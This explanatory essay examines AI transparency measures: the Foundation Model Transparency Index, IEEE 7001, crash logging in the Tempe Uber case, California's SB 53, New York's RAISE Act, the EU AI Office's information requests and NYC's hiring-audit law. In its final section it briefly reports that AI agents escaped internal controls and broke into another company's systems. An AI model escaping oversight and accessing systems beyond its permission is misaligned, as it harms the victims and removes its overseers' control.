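These rebuttals probably make the scores more accurate, since a researcher can easily miss a document. But they also make a score partly a measure of how much work a company puts into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. Some of that gap seems to reflect real openness, because these companies also scored higher (4.6 out of 6, compared with 3.5) on six indicators that depend on material anyone could find, such as a change log.

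IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Midjourney and xAI scored 14.

### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two averages come from different questions and different companies. The drop alone therefore does not show that companies became much more secretive.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones. Some became harder to meet. In 2024 a company could earn a point by partially describing what its model could do, and Wan and colleagues admit that earlier editions rewarded answers as uninformative as "text generation". The 2025 version requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier, because companies now have to name only their five largest data sources, or can earn a point by explaining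 that a supplier holds the information.

The change in which companies were scored mattered even more. Four newcomers averaged about 22 points, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged over 60 the year before. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. Seven of the nine scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer offset much of the loss. Even this 6-point fall reflects changes in the questions as well as in the companies' behaviour.

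Comparing individual answers gives better evidence that some companies became less open. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's own results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

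The 2025 edition, published that December, still appears to be the latest. A 2026 edition would be more informative if it kept the same indicators.

### Whether companies can game the score

Companies can learn from a published rubric what to write. When the researchers added example answers in 2025, IBM copied their format in almost all of its answers. That makes answers easier to compare and may be harmless, but it also shows how closely a motivated company can follow the marking scheme. All indicators count equally, so a company earns as much for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing the results of risk tests. It earns the point for risk tests even if it reports that its model failed all of them.

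Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what they see, and that an organisation can hide important facts among many unimportant ones. Disclosure can then replace responsibility, because an organisation that has published a risk can leave the public to deal with it.

Wan and colleagues reply fairly well to the first complaint. They tightened the indicators that had rewarded empty answers, and a company can no longer call a test reproducible unless it releases the code and prompts. They also see the index as a way to change what companies do. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, much of it because the researchers had asked. Companies' efforts to raise their scores are useful if they have to reveal something valuable to do it.

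Their reply to the criticism about responsibility is weaker. They treat transparency as a means to other social goals and hope that policymakers, journalists and customers will use the information, but the index does not record whether anyone does. Its own results suggest that outsiders would often struggle to check what they read:

| Subject of the tests | Companies that published results | Companies that published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
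|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | 12 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Risks the model poses | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Whether safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy that a score can't assess. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. But security doesn't always require secrecy. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, earned a point for describing in enough detail how they protect their models from theft.

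### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the international engineers' association IEEE (2021), sets separate transparency requirements for each audience. It covers autonomous systems, from robots and cars to loan software. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the standard, explain the draft in *IEEE P7001*.

The standard has five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a level from 0 to 5 for each. Every level from 1 upwards describes something an assessor can check is present or absent. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive guide, and level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" Level 4 lets the user ask what the robot would do in some other situation.

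Scoring each audience separately prevents a good manual from making up for a missing accident log. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply stating that a system complies with the standard would be misleading, because level 1 for a single audience is enough to comply. An honest claim lists the level reached for each of the five audiences and the evidence for it. Winfield and colleagues provide such a list for an imaginary robot teddy bear, which reaches level 2 for investigators once its designers add a data recorder.

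The level of transparency a product needs depends on a separate assessment of the harm it could do, not on the standard itself. In one example, a hospital vacuum cleaner needs only level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car should probably have a much higher level.

### What a crash log must record

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board had detailed data from the car, so the case shows what each level of logging would have contributed. The middle column follows Winfield and colleagues' summary of the levels for robots.

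| Level for investigators | What the system must provide | What it would have shown in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during the accident | A woman crossing the road in front of the car |
| 2 | Time-stamped sensor readings, user commands and outputs to the machinery | The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake in time |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, plus high-level decisions | The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact |
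| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well | The software kept changing its mind about what she was, and each change discarded the history it needed to predict her path |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | The same sequence, in a form that is easier to follow and check |

The record of reasons revealed a design fault in the software, which did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With only level 2, an investigator might have blamed the brakes instead.

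Even a level 4 log would not have shown who was responsible. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone. The Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. The second finding required company records as well as data from the car. The standard partly covers such records under its levels for lawyers, which include a risk assessment at level 2 and a full audit trail of how the company managed quality and ethical risks at level 4. An audit trail for a crash should also identify the software version, who approved it, which tests it had failed and who chose to disable a safeguard.

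Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that it was sometimes difficult to foresee what people would want the information for, which made it hard to decide what to require. An assessor can confirm that a log exists without learning whether it is good enough to explain an accident. A test with planted flaws could fill this gap:

1. Engineers stage crashes in a simulator, each with a known cause, such as a blocked sensor, a misread object, a wrong prediction or a disabled brake. In some crashes the software is not at fault.
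2. Investigators who don't know the causes receive only the log and the company records.
3. The engineers count how often the investigators name the true cause, and how often they blame software that worked properly.
4. Other investigators repeat the exercise with less detailed logs, to find out which records make a difference.

The engineers should also feed the recorded sensor data back into the same version of the software. If it makes a different decision, the log has left something out. They also need to check the logged reasons, because a neural network's "reason" may be an explanation that another program produced afterwards, which may not accurately reflect how the network made the decision. The drafters disagreed about whether investigators should get raw data or an interpretation, because an interpretation can introduce errors.

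The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as the bank's credit model, to log events automatically. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that recent amendments delay the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027.

### California and New York

Governments have begun to require records from companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

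These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) explains that covered developers must also post a report on each new model with its intended uses and restrictions. Anyone can check whether these documents exist and whether a company's public conduct contradicts them. These checks have some legal weight because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

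The most revealing records are not public. Every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of these incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes. The public therefore had no count of incidents during the law's first year, although it could count frameworks. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

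The law also doesn't require companies to hire independent auditors. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft required a yearly outside audit of whether developers followed their own safety rules. Legislators removed this requirement. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, predicted in February 2026 that audits might return under the next governor, and thought it too soon to judge the law.

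Pressure to check companies' claims had grown by November. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as relying on companies to design and disclose their safety practices and on government bodies to verify their claims. It supports the law as a first step, but finds that California needs better capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A week later, the state recommended further legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

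A company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* A short list of incidents could therefore mean that little went wrong or that the definition of an incident excluded much of what did.

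New York's RAISE Act will take a similar approach from January 2027. As signed in December 2025, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office that will issue annual reports. There is no evidence yet of how well the law works.

### The EU's first information requests

The EU's AI Office can demand information that the public never sees. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documents from makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents makers of these models, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, probably the date the news became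 official, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests that week.

One set of requests concerned safety, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said about 10 companies received safety requests and 20 received copyright requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026). Mondaq reports more than 30 for copyright alone, but this may be the total for both sets, because Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) cites a Commission figure of more than 30 companies overall.

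The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

That threat makes the answers more credible than answers to a voluntary questionnaire. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can also test the model, which no reader of a transparency report can require. But the answers go to the regulator, so outsiders still can't judge whether the companies' safety practices are good or whether the regulator asked the right questions.

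The copyright requests concern the summaries that companies must publish of the content they used to train their models. The recipients had not published theirs, which outsiders can check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary should help copyright holders assess what types of content a company used and whether it respected the conditions for collecting it. The summary includes a list of all large publicly available datasets. An author could find a dataset known to contain her book on that list, but it would be harder for her to prove that a company had left one out.

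Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and businesses that build on a model have a legal right to complain about its maker. The number of complaints that lead to a correction would measure the law's success much better than the number of summaries published.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, an older disclosure law, New York City's Local Law 144, has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

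For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that almost all the employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell the cases apart.

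The published audits were also hard to interpret. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were higher. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with bad results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, which would leave mostly good results among the published audits.

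In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The number of violations a regulator records may depend more on how thoroughly it checks than on how companies behave.

The four laws leave outsiders able to check different things:

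| Law | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether a company has published its framework and model reports, and whether its public conduct contradicts them | Individual incident reports and quarterly risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Whether a company has published its safety protocol | Much of the evidence that the company follows it |
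| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Whether a company has published a training-data summary, and whether known datasets appear in it | Technical documents and answers to the AI Office |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Whether an employer has posted an audit and a notice, and the ratios it reports | Whether an employer that posted nothing uses a tool the law covers |

### Counting what happens after disclosure

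Accountability means that someone can discover a fault, get it corrected and make the responsible party answer for it. Publishing every required document does not guarantee any of this, and accountability is possible without a published document, as when an outsider traces an attack to a company's model.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped internal controls and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Outside researchers later identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents, according to Merken and Scarcella. The number of faults found by outsiders is a useful measure because the company doesn't control it. But the number also rises when more people are looking, so a regulator should not treat an increase as proof that a company has become less safe.

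Comparing lists of incidents would show more. SB 53 requires California to accept reports from the public as well as from companies. Suppose the companies report 30 incidents, outsiders separately report 20, and 12 are on both lists. The companies have then reported 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 60%. If those 20 are typical, the companies' 30 reports are also about 60% of the total, so about 50 incidents occurred:

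estimated total = (30 × 20) ÷ 12 = 50

The true total is probably higher, because companies are more likely to report incidents that outsiders can see. The state could make this estimate from its confidential files, but the public could not, because it cannot match individual incidents to an anonymised total.

A regulator could record when someone first reported each fault, when the company claimed to have fixed it and whether an independent test confirmed the repair. The test matters because a repair can make a model worse, as happened when users removed suspicious concepts from the bird classifier.

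Responsibility is harder to measure, because investigators may trace a fault to one party while another is penalised. After the Tempe crash, the Safety Board criticised both Uber and the safety driver. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber's car had recorded enough data to explain its part in the crash, but that data did not determine who was held responsible in court. To measure accountability, a regulator would need to record, for each serious fault, who had the power to prevent it and who bore the consequences.
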